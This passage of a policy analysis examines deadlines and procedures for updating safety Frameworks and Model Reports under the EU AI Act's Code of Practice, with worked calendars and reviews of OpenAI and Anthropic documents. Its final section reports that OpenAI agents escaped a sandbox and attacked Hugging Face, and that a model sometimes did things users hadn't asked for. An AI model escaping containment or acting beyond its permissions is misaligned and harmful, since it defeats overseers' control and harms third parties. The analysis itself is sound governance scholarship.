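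The public may see even less, since signatories only have to publish summaries where necessary. METR's example Framework, which also draws on California's AI safety law, SB 53, is stricter and commits the company to publishing any materially modified Framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

On balance, a signatory may relax a particular rule if the Framework as a whole remains state of the art and still ensures that the risks are acceptable, but not merely because a model would otherwise fail. Even a permissible change can affect the Model Reports. For example, a signatory that replaces monthly tests with quarterly ones must check whether any Justification relied on the monthly tests.

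A new rule also shouldn't excuse earlier breaches. If staff missed three monthly tests before the company switched to quarterly testing, the adherence review should still list all three, because the monthly requirement applied at the time.

### The 12-month clock for several models

Suppose a company released model A on 7 August 2025 and its successor, model B, six months later, on 7 February 2026. Measure 1.3 counts the 12 months from the placing of "the model" on the market, in the singular, but the Framework covers both models. The wording allows at least three readings:

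| Reading | Annual assessments due by |
|---|---|
| One clock, starting with the first model | 7 August 2026, 7 August 2027 and so on |
| A separate clock for each model | 7 August 2026, 7 February 2027, 7 August 2027, 7 February 2028 and so on |
| One clock that restarts with each new model | 7 February 2027, or later if the company releases another model first |

The third reading is the least plausible, because under it a company that released a new model every 11 months would never have to carry out an annual assessment.

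Counting the review period separately for each model fits the singular wording best. But a company with two evenly spaced releases a year would then have to review the same company-wide rules every six months, and one with four would have to do so every three months. The drafters proposed a six-month interval for adequacy assessments in the second draft but later dropped it, so they are unlikely to have meant to reintroduce it this way.

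A single annual assessment is the most practical solution, and METR's example Framework provides for one company-wide review at least every 12 months. One assessment can meet both models' separate deadlines if it covers both models and "every 12 months" means at least once in each 12-month period. Model B's first period runs from 7 February 2026 to 7 February 2027, so an assessment on 7 August 2026 falls within it.

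On this view, the company's first annual assessment was due by 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Even if the company had withdrawn model A before that date, it would have needed to do the assessment, because the Framework still applied to model B.

Model B has no separate reassessment deadline if it comes from the same pre-training run as model A, because the Commission's guidelines then treat the two as one model.

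Whichever reading applies, the release of model B can require an earlier assessment if the model's abilities exceed those anticipated in the Framework. Suppose the company completes this assessment on 1 February 2026, shortly before the release. The phrase "whichever is sooner" suggests that it can replace the one due in August, provided that it covers adequacy and adherence for all the company's models. The next assessment would then be due by 1 February 2027, because waiting until August 2027 would leave 18 months between assessments. A narrower review, such as one covering a single incident or safeguard, would leave the August 2026 date unchanged.

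## Deadlines and notification to the AI Office

Most deadlines in the Code run from an event, such as a release, a discovery or the company's approval of a document. The exceptions are the annual Framework assessment and a six-monthly rule for the most capable models. An update to a Model Report usually has two deadlines, one for completing it and one for giving the AI Office access. The table lists every update deadline in the text by Samwald and colleagues. Incident reports have separate, shorter deadlines.

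| Starting event | What the company must do | Deadline | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company notifies the Commission of a systemic-risk model | Confirm its first Framework | Within four weeks, and at least two weeks before the model's release | None |
| The company confirms its Framework or a Framework update | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days | None |
| The company releases a model | Assess the Framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | None |
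| A Framework assessment ends | Update the Framework as appropriate | Without undue delay | None |
| The company releases a model | Give the AI Office access to the Model Report | By the time of release | Delay of up to 15 business days |
| The company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update | Complete a Full risk assessment and update the Model Report | Before the change reaches the market | None |
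| The company becomes aware of any other grounds for an update | Complete a Full risk assessment and update the Model Report | Within a reasonable amount of time | None |
| One of the company's most capable models is on the market | Provide the AI Office with an updated Model Report | At least every six months | Model unchanged; more capable model coming in less than a month; model similarly safe or safer for every identified risk |
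| The company confirms a Model Report update | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days | Delay of up to 15 business days |
| A reference model loses its status | Find a new one, or apply the whole Code to the model compared with it | Within six months | None |

### The first Framework

Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The notification can therefore come while the model is still in training. The provider then has four weeks from the notification to confirm its first Framework.

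A company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model's release, so the earlier of the two dates is the deadline. Suppose a company releases its first systemic-risk model on 1 September 2026. If it notifies the Commission on 1 June, it must confirm the Framework by 29 June. If it notifies the Commission on 10 August, the four weeks end on 7 September, so the deadline is 18 August, two weeks before release. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office access, so the Office would have the Framework by 25 August, a week before release.

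### Changes that a company makes itself

When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires updating the safety documentation, it must finish the full risk assessment and the documentation update before it puts the changed model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says the full process is due before a significant update to an existing model.

The deadline depends only on release in the EU market, so a company that gives a new tool to American customers on 2 November and to European customers on 16 November seems to have until 16 November to make the update. It still needs to have found the risks acceptable before 2 November, because Measure 4.2 covers any use of the model. A trial with a few European customers probably counts as offering the change on the market, so a staged launch wouldn't postpone the deadline. If the company uses the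 changed model only internally, the update is due within a reasonable time.

If researchers publish a jailbreak, the company can install a new filter the same day and finish the documentation update within a reasonable time, because the jailbreak triggers the update. On a strict reading, the filter is itself a deliberate change, so the company would have to complete the update first and leave the model exposed for weeks. Treating the jailbreak as the trigger fits the duty to reduce risks continuously.

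### What counts as a reasonable time

For all other grounds, Measure 7.6 says an update "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time". The company has some flexibility in how long it takes, but the deadline is probably more than a recommendation, even though most measures use "will" instead of "should". Under Commitment 7, the company has promised to keep the report up to date as Measure 7.6 specifies.

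The Code comes closest to giving a figure in Appendix 3.4, which gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate time for evaluation teams to design, run and analyse their tests for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. If an update requires new evaluations, a reasonable time can therefore hardly be less than four weeks, and the company also needs time to write the report and get it approved.

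Suppose a company learns on Monday 5 October 2026 that one of its hacking tests was faulty. Twenty business days of testing would end on 2 November. With two more weeks for risk analysis, drafting and approval, the company would finish on 16 November, six weeks after the discovery. Six weeks would be hard to justify if the company only had to correct a scoring error and could reuse the rest of its earlier assessment.

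If an outside evaluator had found the flaw, the company normally couldn't delay publication of the finding for more than 30 business days, which in this example also end on 16 November. If the company took longer over its update, the public might read about the flaw before the AI Office had the revised Justification.

Six months is a sensible outer limit for an update prompted by evidence of a problem. The Code requires routine updates every six months for the most capable models, even when nobody suspects a problem, so a prompted update should come sooner. How much sooner depends on the risk, since recital (c) makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to it. A company that has switched off the affected feature can also justify taking longer than one that has left it running.

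The period begins when "the Signatory becomes aware" of the grounds. The Code doesn't specify who in the company has to know. If only the board's knowledge counted, slow internal reporting would extend the deadline, so it should probably be enough that the team responsible for the tests knows.

The AI Office could settle some of these questions, because the European Commission says it may issue guidance on concepts in the Code. The Signatory Taskforce met in July 2026, but CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) doesn't list update deadlines among the topics.

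### The six-month rule

Measure 7.6 sets a fixed update interval for any model that is among a company's "respective most capable models available on the market". "Respective" means each company's models are compared with one another, so the rule also applies to a company whose best model is weaker than its competitors'. More than one model can qualify, for instance if one is the company's best at programming and another is its best at biology.

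The updated report must be based on a new full risk assessment. METR reads the rule the same way, and its example Framework schedules a full assessment at least every six months. The company must provide the report to the AI Office by the deadline, so the five business days for access don't extend it. If an update is due on 1 March 2027 and the evaluations take 20 business days, the company has to start them before 1 February to leave time for writing.

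There are three exceptions:

1. **The model hasn't changed.** No update is due if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are the same as when the company last gave the AI Office a report. The word "materially", which appears in the general list of grounds, is missing here. Read literally, even a minor change ends the exception.
2. **A more capable model is coming.** The company may skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. This depends on a plan, and plans change. If an update is due on 1 March and the company postpones the new model from 22 March to May, it can no longer rely on the exception and its update is late. A careful company would prepare the update anyway.
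3. **The model is similarly safe or safer.** The comparison must succeed for every identified systemic risk, so one failure is enough to make the update due.

The exceptions do not affect the general test. If a company discovers in January that its Justification no longer holds, it has to update the report even if it plans to release a more capable model in February.

### Access for the AI Office

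The five business days begin when the company confirms an update, that is, when the update has the required approvals. Measure 7.6, however, requires the update to be "completed", rather than "confirmed", before a deliberate change goes live. A report that still lacks a required approval is hard to call complete, since the approver may send it back. A company might still argue that it can launch with a completed report and collect the approvals later, which would also postpone the date for access.

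According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies must submit Frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, a secure document-exchange platform. They also use it to submit incident reports and to notify the Commission of a new systemic-risk model. The Commission has offered instructions for download since July 2025 on its page *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Measure 7.7 also mentions a publicly accessible link, which would suit only a company willing to publish its whole report.

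### The delay and the interim report

A company may delay giving the AI Office a Model Report, or an update to one, by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim Model Report without delay. This option does not apply to the Framework.

The interim report must contain the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5: the Justification, the conditions under which it would fail, the account of the decision to proceed, and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. It need not include the test results, sample outputs, description of the safeguards or reports by outside evaluators. The AI Office therefore receives the company's argument before most of the evidence. The interim report still commits the company to a Justification and a list of failure conditions that the AI Office can compare with the full report.

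The delay applies only to submitting the report, not to finishing it. This is slightly odd, because a company with a finished report shouldn't need three weeks to submit it. The drafters may have wanted to let companies finish writing after the launch, but the text doesn't say so.

The Code doesn't explain how the AI Office judges good faith or whether a company has to ask in advance. The European Commission said that if signatories couldn't implement every measure immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them, because the Code was so new. That reason is weaker more than a year later. A company that used the delay for every release, or whose full reports contradicted its interim ones, would probably find it harder to convince the AI Office that it acted in good faith.

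The stated purpose of the delay is to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model". An update prompted by an incident or a faulty test is unrelated to a launch, so the delay probably isn't available for it. Whether the delay covers a new tool for an existing model is less clear, because under the Commission's guidelines a company places a model on the market only once. The launch of a version with a new tool can still plausibly count, because Measure 7.7 expressly extends the delay to updates, and "model" in the Code can mean a single version where the context requires it.

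### A worked calendar

Suppose a company releases its only systemic-risk model on Tuesday 1 September 2026 and gives the AI Office the Model Report the same day. It then plans a new tool that would materially undermine the Justification. It completes a Full risk assessment, confirms the updated report on Friday 13 November and launches the tool on Monday 16 November.

| Date | Event or deadline |
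|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Release of the model; Model Report with the AI Office |
| 13 November 2026 | Confirmation of the update |
| 16 November 2026 | Launch of the tool |
| 20 November 2026 | Access to the update due |
| 4 December 2026 | Access due with the delay, if the 15 business days replace the five |
| 11 December 2026 | Access due with the delay, if the 15 business days follow the five |
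| 1 March 2027 | Six-monthly update due, if the clock runs from the first report |
| 20 May 2027 | Six-monthly update due, if the clock restarted with access on 20 November |
| 1 September 2027 | Annual Framework assessment due |

11 December fits the wording better than 4 December, because delaying something "by" 15 business days normally means adding them to the original deadline. The delay must also work this way for a first Model Report, which is due at release, so the company in the example could have provided its first report as late as 22 September. Still, 4 December fits the Code's purpose better because the AI Office would get the evidence sooner, so a cautious company would aim for that date or agree on one with the AI Office.

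The dates exclude weekends but not public holidays, because the Code doesn't define "business day". If an American company also excluded Thanksgiving, on 26 November, the two later dates would move to 7 and 14 December, while the 20 November deadline would stay the same.

The six-month period for updates could run from the first report or restart each time the company provides an updated one. The second reading is more convincing because the rule limits how old the AI Office's information may get, and the November update replaces the whole report after a Full risk assessment. The exception for unchanged models also refers to the last report or update that the AI Office received. A weakness of this reading is that late delivery also postpones the next deadline. If the company gave access only on 11 December, the next update would be due on 11 June 2027.

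If the next update after November's came on 1 September 2027, the gap would be more than nine months, which is hard to reconcile with "at least every six months". A company might still argue for that date by counting in fixed six-month periods and saying that the November update already covers the period up to 1 March.

If the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the November update, the first exception applies and no six-monthly update is due, so the choice between March and May does not matter.

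The Framework assessment has its own deadline, which updating the Model Report in November doesn't reset. If the company assesses the Framework on 1 September 2027 and confirms a new version on 22 September, it must give the AI Office access to that version by 29 September.

### No prior approval

In the calendar, the AI Office may not see the updated report until four days after the tool goes live, or 25 days if the company uses the longest possible delay. The Code permits this, since it gives the AI Office no power to approve a model or a change in advance, and a company can launch without waiting for a reply. A first Model Report is due "by the time" of release, so it may arrive on the same day as the model. The AI Office considers good faith only when deciding whether a report may come late.

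Waiting for approval would slow down harmless improvements, and a regulator would need enough experts to judge each report quickly. The company must also finish its own assessment before the launch, so the tool doesn't reach customers untested. But for some days or weeks, the AI Office can't check that assessment. This is a limited problem if the company runs the tool on its own servers, because it can switch the tool off if the AI Office finds a mistake. The problem is much more serious for a new version with published weights, since people will have downloaded copies that the company can't recall.

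A company can reduce the problem by confirming earlier. If it had confirmed the update on 2 November, access would have been due by 9 November, a week before the launch.

### Confidentiality, records and small companies

Companies must give the AI Office an unredacted Framework. In a Model Report, they may redact only what national security laws require them to withhold. This could apply to an American developer that has tested its model on classified nuclear material. They may not redact information because it is a trade secret.

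Recital (d) states that the AI Office will handle the information in accordance with Article 78 of the AI Act. Recipients must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and have effective cybersecurity, according to a summary of that article reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter. The recital also states that the AI Office will understand information about future plans as subject to change, so a company can describe a tool in its six-month outlook and later drop it without breaking a promise.

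Under Measure 10.1, the company must also keep more detailed records and provide them on request. These include up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safeguards and, as far as the company knows, how the model fits into AI systems. The company must keep them for at least ten years after the model's release, which in the example means until at least 1 September 2036. The period doesn't restart with an update, so a company could discard records of a change made in the ninth year within two years of making it. The company may keep records of its key decisions in different places and compile them only when the AI Office asks.

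Measure 10.1 doesn't expressly require a company to keep superseded versions of its records. The Transparency chapter, as Zacherl reproduces it, requires this for its own model documentation, but that doesn't bind a company that signed only the safety chapter. Keeping old Model Reports is still sensible, because a changelog is hard to check without the version it describes.

Small and medium-sized companies may write shorter Model Reports, but the Code gives them no extra time. Recital (h) mentions that they may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but the measures on deadlines include no such exemption. These companies can ask the AI Office for help finding and supporting outside evaluators, which may save time during an update.

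### When public summaries must change

Measure 10.2, on public summaries, also covers updates to the Framework and the Model Reports. The company must publish a summary of an update if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A Model Report's summary must describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The company doesn't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model, or for the Framework if all its models are in that class.

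Recital (e) stresses cooperation with the businesses that build on a model, and with researchers and civil society, in understanding the model's effects. These groups can't contribute much if they don't know what has changed. This counts against the argument a company could make that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office has the full report.

For the tool in the calendar, a new summary would be necessary if, for example, businesses had designed their own safeguards around the old one and the tool made those safeguards inadequate. If the update had only corrected a test score by a few points without changing the conclusion, the old summary could probably stay. Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for publication, but a summary that wrongly describes a model as unable to browse the web can mislead people from the day the tool goes live, so the company should replace it by then.

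## What signatories have done so far

Model Reports go to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. To learn how signatories keep their safety documents current, outsiders have to rely on published frameworks, company statements and system cards. A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards, and companies usually publish it at launch.

These sources can show that a company has written a rule or tested a changed model before releasing it, but not whether an updated Model Report reached the AI Office within five business days. The lack of a published summary doesn't prove a breach either, because signatories have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

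Outsiders can't tell when the first Model Reports arrived. In February 2026, Christoph expected a developer's compliance team to start on the first one that spring, but any signatory that released a new systemic-risk model in the autumn of 2025 should have supplied a report by the time of release. Christoph also proposed a standard evaluation summary that would name the version tested, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods and the statistical tests. He wanted regulators in other countries to be able to reuse the results, but the summary would also make two versions of the same report easier to compare.

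### Company practice before the final Code

Much of what the drafters proposed already had some precedent in the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with safety frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. For most of the measures in the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, the study found relevant passages from at least five companies.

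The study came out on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code replaced the text it describes. Its main finding is about most measures, so it may not hold for the ones on revising a report or reassessing a framework. A relevant passage shows that a company described or promised something, which is weaker evidence than a record of the company doing it. Stelling and colleagues state that their report does not indicate legal compliance.

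### Frameworks published since August 2025

The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the framework versions that several large developers were using in November 2025. A month later, METR listed twelve companies with published safety policies, and Longterm Wiki (2025) reproduces that list. The table combines these lists with later documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Published framework | What is public about updates |
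|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | The second document names the Code and sets out triggers, a six-monthly check, a yearly assessment and a published changelog. OpenAI has also added to a system card after release. |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025), then 3.0 (February 2026) | Complete rewrite in 2026, with periodic Risk Reports |
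| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Current version in November 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (20 August 2025) | Current version in November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier safety policy | On METR's list in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier safety policy | On METR's list in December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None on METR's list in December 2025 | No published policy to update, on METR's count |

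Google DeepMind and xAI issued their versions of these safety policies within eight weeks of the duties beginning, but the timing doesn't show that the Code prompted them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later, so developers had reasons to write and revise them before the Code existed.

In November 2025, the public frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic were both older than the Code, which both companies had signed. They may still have had up-to-date Frameworks, because the document a company gives the AI Office can differ from the one on its website. Similarly, Mistral's absence from METR's list shows only that METR counted no published policy from the company, since a signatory can keep its Framework confidential.

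### A written update procedure

METR's example framework shows what a complete procedure could look like. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain so that companies could copy it. The August 2025 version followed the final Code, and METR revised it in November to cover California's SB 53. The newer version is colour-coded to show whether each passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither.

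The procedure begins with lighter tests. The imaginary developer runs them:

- each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles;
- after each phase of post-training;
- before it gives new teams access to the model;
- before it gives the model new tools;
- before it uses the model for significant internal operations;
- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks.

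A training run that grows from 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ operations would pass three of the compute points. At every point, the developer checks which risk tier the model is in.

If the tests or other evidence reveal a material change, the developer carries out a full risk assessment. METR extends this to changes in the "underlying assumptions" of the decision that the risks are acceptable, a phrase that captures the main idea of Measure 7.6. The developer then issues an updated report with a version number, dates and a changelog. The report may refer to earlier reports for unchanged sections. Within five business days of confirmation, the developer sends the update to everyone who received the original.

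New versions of the framework need approval from both the board-level body that oversees risk and the auditors who report to the board independently of management. This makes the date of confirmation easy to establish. If a company doesn't specify who approves an update, it is unclear when the five business days begin.

METR also keeps a changelog for the example itself. The August 2025 entry lists additions and removals, including the removal of the passages on red-teaming and some requirements for public transparency. METR explains there that it made the changes because the final Code differed from the third draft. The entry links to a line-by-line comparison of the two versions. A company that recorded its changes this way would find it hard to hide a weakened rule. The November version gives inconsistent dates for its last update, with 18 November in the introduction and 26 November in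 the changelog.

The example goes beyond the Code, which requires no Model Report for a model that a company never releases. Every three months, the developer reports to the AI Office and the Californian authorities on the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, including those it hasn't released.

METR doesn't present the example as a recommendation. It says it doesn't believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that the example may not fully comply with the Code. A signatory that copied it would have a clear procedure but would still need its own tiers, tests and reasons.

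### OpenAI's account of its own practice

As of the dates in the table, OpenAI has published more about its update rules under the Code than any other company listed is known to have published. It released its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the duties began. The company calls the document the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code and also uses it to comply with SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework remains in force as OpenAI's own approach to severe risks.

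OpenAI described its work on the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. It cited its pre-release testing, its system cards, its network of outside testers and its two frameworks, which it said help turn principles into decisions on matters such as model reporting, incident response and "ongoing updates". The post doesn't identify any Model Report or update to one, or give the date of any Framework assessment. It also doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had acknowledged ten days earlier. The post shows little more than that OpenAI accepts the Code as a standard for its work.

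OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more useful because its rules can be compared with the measures by Samwald and colleagues.

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| General test for a Model Report update | Reasonable grounds to believe that the Justification has been materially undermined | Almost the same wording |
| Examples of grounds | Five, including near misses, similar models and better tests | Three: materially changed capabilities, use or integrations that materially increase risk, a serious incident |
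| Most capable models | Updated report at least every six months | Decision every six months on whether to update |
| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances unchanged | Capabilities not materially changed |
| Lighter tests | At trigger points set in the Framework | "From time to time", for instance when an updated model comes out |
| Yearly Framework assessment | Counted from a model's release | Counted from the dates on which the Code and SB 53 took effect |
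| Failure to follow the Framework | Remediation plan if there is a risk of future failures | Remediation plan for any failure found |
| Framework changelog | For every update | For material updates, published within 30 days |

OpenAI's commitments differ most from the Code on the six-monthly rule. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI commits only to "determine whether to update". On a charitable reading the difference is smaller, because OpenAI lists just three cases in which it won't consider an update necessary, which could imply that it will update in all others.

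The first of those cases is still wider than in the Code. If OpenAI gave its best model access to a payment system without changing the model's capabilities, the model's affordances would change. The Code's exception for unchanged models would then no longer apply, and the next six-monthly update would be due unless another exception applied. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could skip that update. It could also skip the update for a model that had become more inclined to deceive its users but no more capable. In the third case, for similarly safe or safer models, OpenAI cites Appendix 2.2 but omits the condition that the comparison must succeed for every identified risk.

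The three examples of grounds for an update are less of a concern, because OpenAI introduces them with "for example", so a near miss or a faulty test could still count under its general criterion. Elsewhere in the document, the company commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which a Justification would fail. It treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, which is a sound starting point for deciding when later tests call for an update.

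OpenAI promises more than the Code requires in two respects. It will draw up a remediation plan whenever it doesn't follow the Framework, whereas the Code requires one only if there is a risk of further lapses. It will also publish its reasons for material changes, which the Code allows a company to share only with the AI Office. The 30-day limit matches the one that METR's example takes from SB 53, so Californian law may lead to more public disclosure of these reasons than the Code does.

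Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests before release. That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on how many people use a model and for what. But without tiers for manipulation, OpenAI can't say which result would put a model too close to the next tier, so the duty to update depends on less definite signs.

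None of these differences proves a breach. OpenAI may have shortened the rules for the public summary, and the full Framework, which the AI Office receives, may repeat the Code's wording exactly. The summary also sets no deadline for finishing an update or for giving the AI Office access to it, though the full Framework may. But the public text alone is not enough to hold OpenAI to the Code's six-monthly rule.

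### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic instead rewrote its existing policy. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, is built around periodic Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. The company also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

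A periodic Risk Report resembles the Code's six-monthly update and could supply much of its content, but it can't replace the updates that specific events trigger. Suppose a company publishes a Risk Report in March and plans the next for September. In May, it wants to launch a tool that materially undermines the Justification for its best model. Under Measure 7.6, it has to finish a new risk assessment and an updated Model Report before the launch, rather than waiting until September.

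An earlier Anthropic document shows how informative such reports can be. In the summer of 2025, the company wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR cites this report throughout the example framework. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent review by METR. It also showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. The Code requires outside evaluators to test models in most cases, but it doesn't require outside review of the finished report.

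One premise in that pilot report was that staff didn't commonly leave any critical part of the research workflow to Claude without frequent human participation and review. This premise could become false without any change to the model if employees hand over more of their work. If the premise were in a Model Report, that shift would be a material change in use and so a possible ground for an update. Because Anthropic stated the premise publicly, outsiders can at least ask whether it still holds.

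Dropping the pledge doesn't release Anthropic from its commitments under the Code. Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to make unacceptable risks acceptable before it proceeds, with no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic would conflict with this measure if it went ahead with a model whose risks it considered unacceptable by the criteria in its Framework, but nothing public shows that it has done so.

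It is also unclear whether Anthropic submits its Responsible Scaling Policy as its Framework. OpenAI keeps its equivalent policy separate from its Framework, and Anthropic may do the same. If the policy is part of the Framework and Anthropic confirmed the new version on 24 February, Anthropic should have given the AI Office access to it by 3 March, with a changelog explaining why it had removed the pledge.

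The older version of Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, was stricter than the Code in one respect. Anthropic committed to having a third party review, roughly once a year, whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Measure 1.3 also requires a yearly review of adherence, but lets the company do it itself.

### New system cards and revised ones

When a company changes a model after release, it can revise the existing system card or publish another. OpenAI did both within a few weeks of launching GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It first published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) for a limited release to trusted partners, then a full card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In August it changed two of the models and described the new versions in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card subtitled "August Updates".

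| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI published | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Preview card | Limited release |
| 9 July | Full card | Launch of the family |
| 3 August | Dated addition to the card of 9 July | New tests of the same models |
| 6 August | Separate card | Changed versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT |

The 3 August addition describes tests with GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a message or web page to make a model disobey its user or developer. It is an example of a company updating a document because testing has improved, not because the model has changed. The card also has a change log. Whether the new tests required an update to the Model Report depends on whether its Justification relied on the models' resistance to such attacks.

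OpenAI wrote that its August updates "are distinct from, and do not replace" the earlier versions. It kept the July version of Sol in its programming tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, while ChatGPT users got the August version. OpenAI therefore offered two versions under the same name at once, distinguished by month. A Model Report has to list both and explain how their risks and safeguards differ.

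OpenAI seems to have kept to this practice. Its *Safety* news page lists a separate update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October 2026. On 26 October, the company covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

When each version gets a new card, the old card still describes the version it was written for, but readers have to piece together a model's current state from several documents. An updated Model Report should spare the AI Office that work.

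#### What the August card shows

OpenAI called the August version of Sol more capable than what ChatGPT users had before. It tested the new versions' biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities at their highest reasoning effort, and concluded that the new versions belonged in the same categories as the July versions, with the same safeguards. This record is evidence that the company reassessed important risks when it changed a released model.

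The August card doesn't establish that OpenAI met Measure 7.6. The company may have updated the Model Report before 6 August, or it may have concluded that the old Justification still held. Finding both versions in the same category supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a model can become much more capable within one category and use up its safety margin. The card can't replace the Model Report because it has no section on harmful manipulation, which the report must cover.

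Another problem is that, for disallowed content, OpenAI mainly compared the August models with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. That comparison makes sense for users, who want to know whether the product has become safer, but the relevant baseline for a Model Report update is the version that the last report described.

Readers also cannot easily calculate the change themselves. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch, and that it changes its tests and grading over time. Adding up small updates from successive cards would therefore combine measurements that are not comparable. The AI Office can avoid this problem by asking the company to test the old and new versions in the same way.

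The card discloses some bad results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the August version's responses complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant, said it hadn't seen a corresponding increase in bad responses in trials with users, and promised to investigate the difference. Self-harm isn't one of the four specified systemic risks, so the decline wouldn't by itself require an update. But the same approach would suit a Model Report if the company later recorded what its investigation found.

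#### A public judgement about materiality

The July card contains a rare public example of a company deciding that a change isn't material. Before launching Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted how often those replies broke its content rules. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% compared with GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that this "does not materially change the model's overall risk profile".

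The judgement is plausible for this kind of content, since two more bad replies in 10,000 are unlikely to cause large-scale harm. The same increase could be serious for replies about biological weapons, so a company can't rely on one percentage for all risks.

Such forecasts could also help with updates. A company could state the expected rate in its Model Report, measure the real rate after release, and treat a large difference as a sign that its assessment was wrong. OpenAI reported that its method had a median error of a factor of about 1.2, so a prediction of 10 cases would typically be off by about 2. But it couldn't properly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much for a fair comparison. To learn from its forecasts, a company has to keep the old method running long enough to test them.

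### OpenAI's rules after the July attack

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise its safety rules (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Two documents it published before the attack show why a revision was needed.

The first is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which lists among its security measures that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" ("egress" means sending data out). Seven weeks after OpenAI published the Framework, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by agents that had escaped such a sandbox. The measure applied to OpenAI's models generally, so its failure was also relevant to the Framework.

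The second is the July system card. A week before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI had written that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra couldn't carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish in its tests, and that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to do things users hadn't asked for, though it rarely did. The attack bears on both statements, but it doesn't necessarily disprove the first, because an unreleased research model played the largest confirmed part and OpenAI may not count Hugging Face's systems as hardened. However, the first statement was still in the card, without qualification, after the 3 August addition. At that time, the public card's summary of cyber risks didn't mention that GPT-5.6 had taken part in a real attack.

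Under the Code, the attack could call for an incident report, an updated Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol and an early Framework assessment. Public evidence exists only for the first, OpenAI's notification to the EU authorities. The announced revision makes a Framework assessment likely, but a company can rewrite its internal rules without following the steps in Measure 1.3. A new Preparedness Framework also wouldn't update the document that the AI Office holds unless OpenAI carried the changes over.

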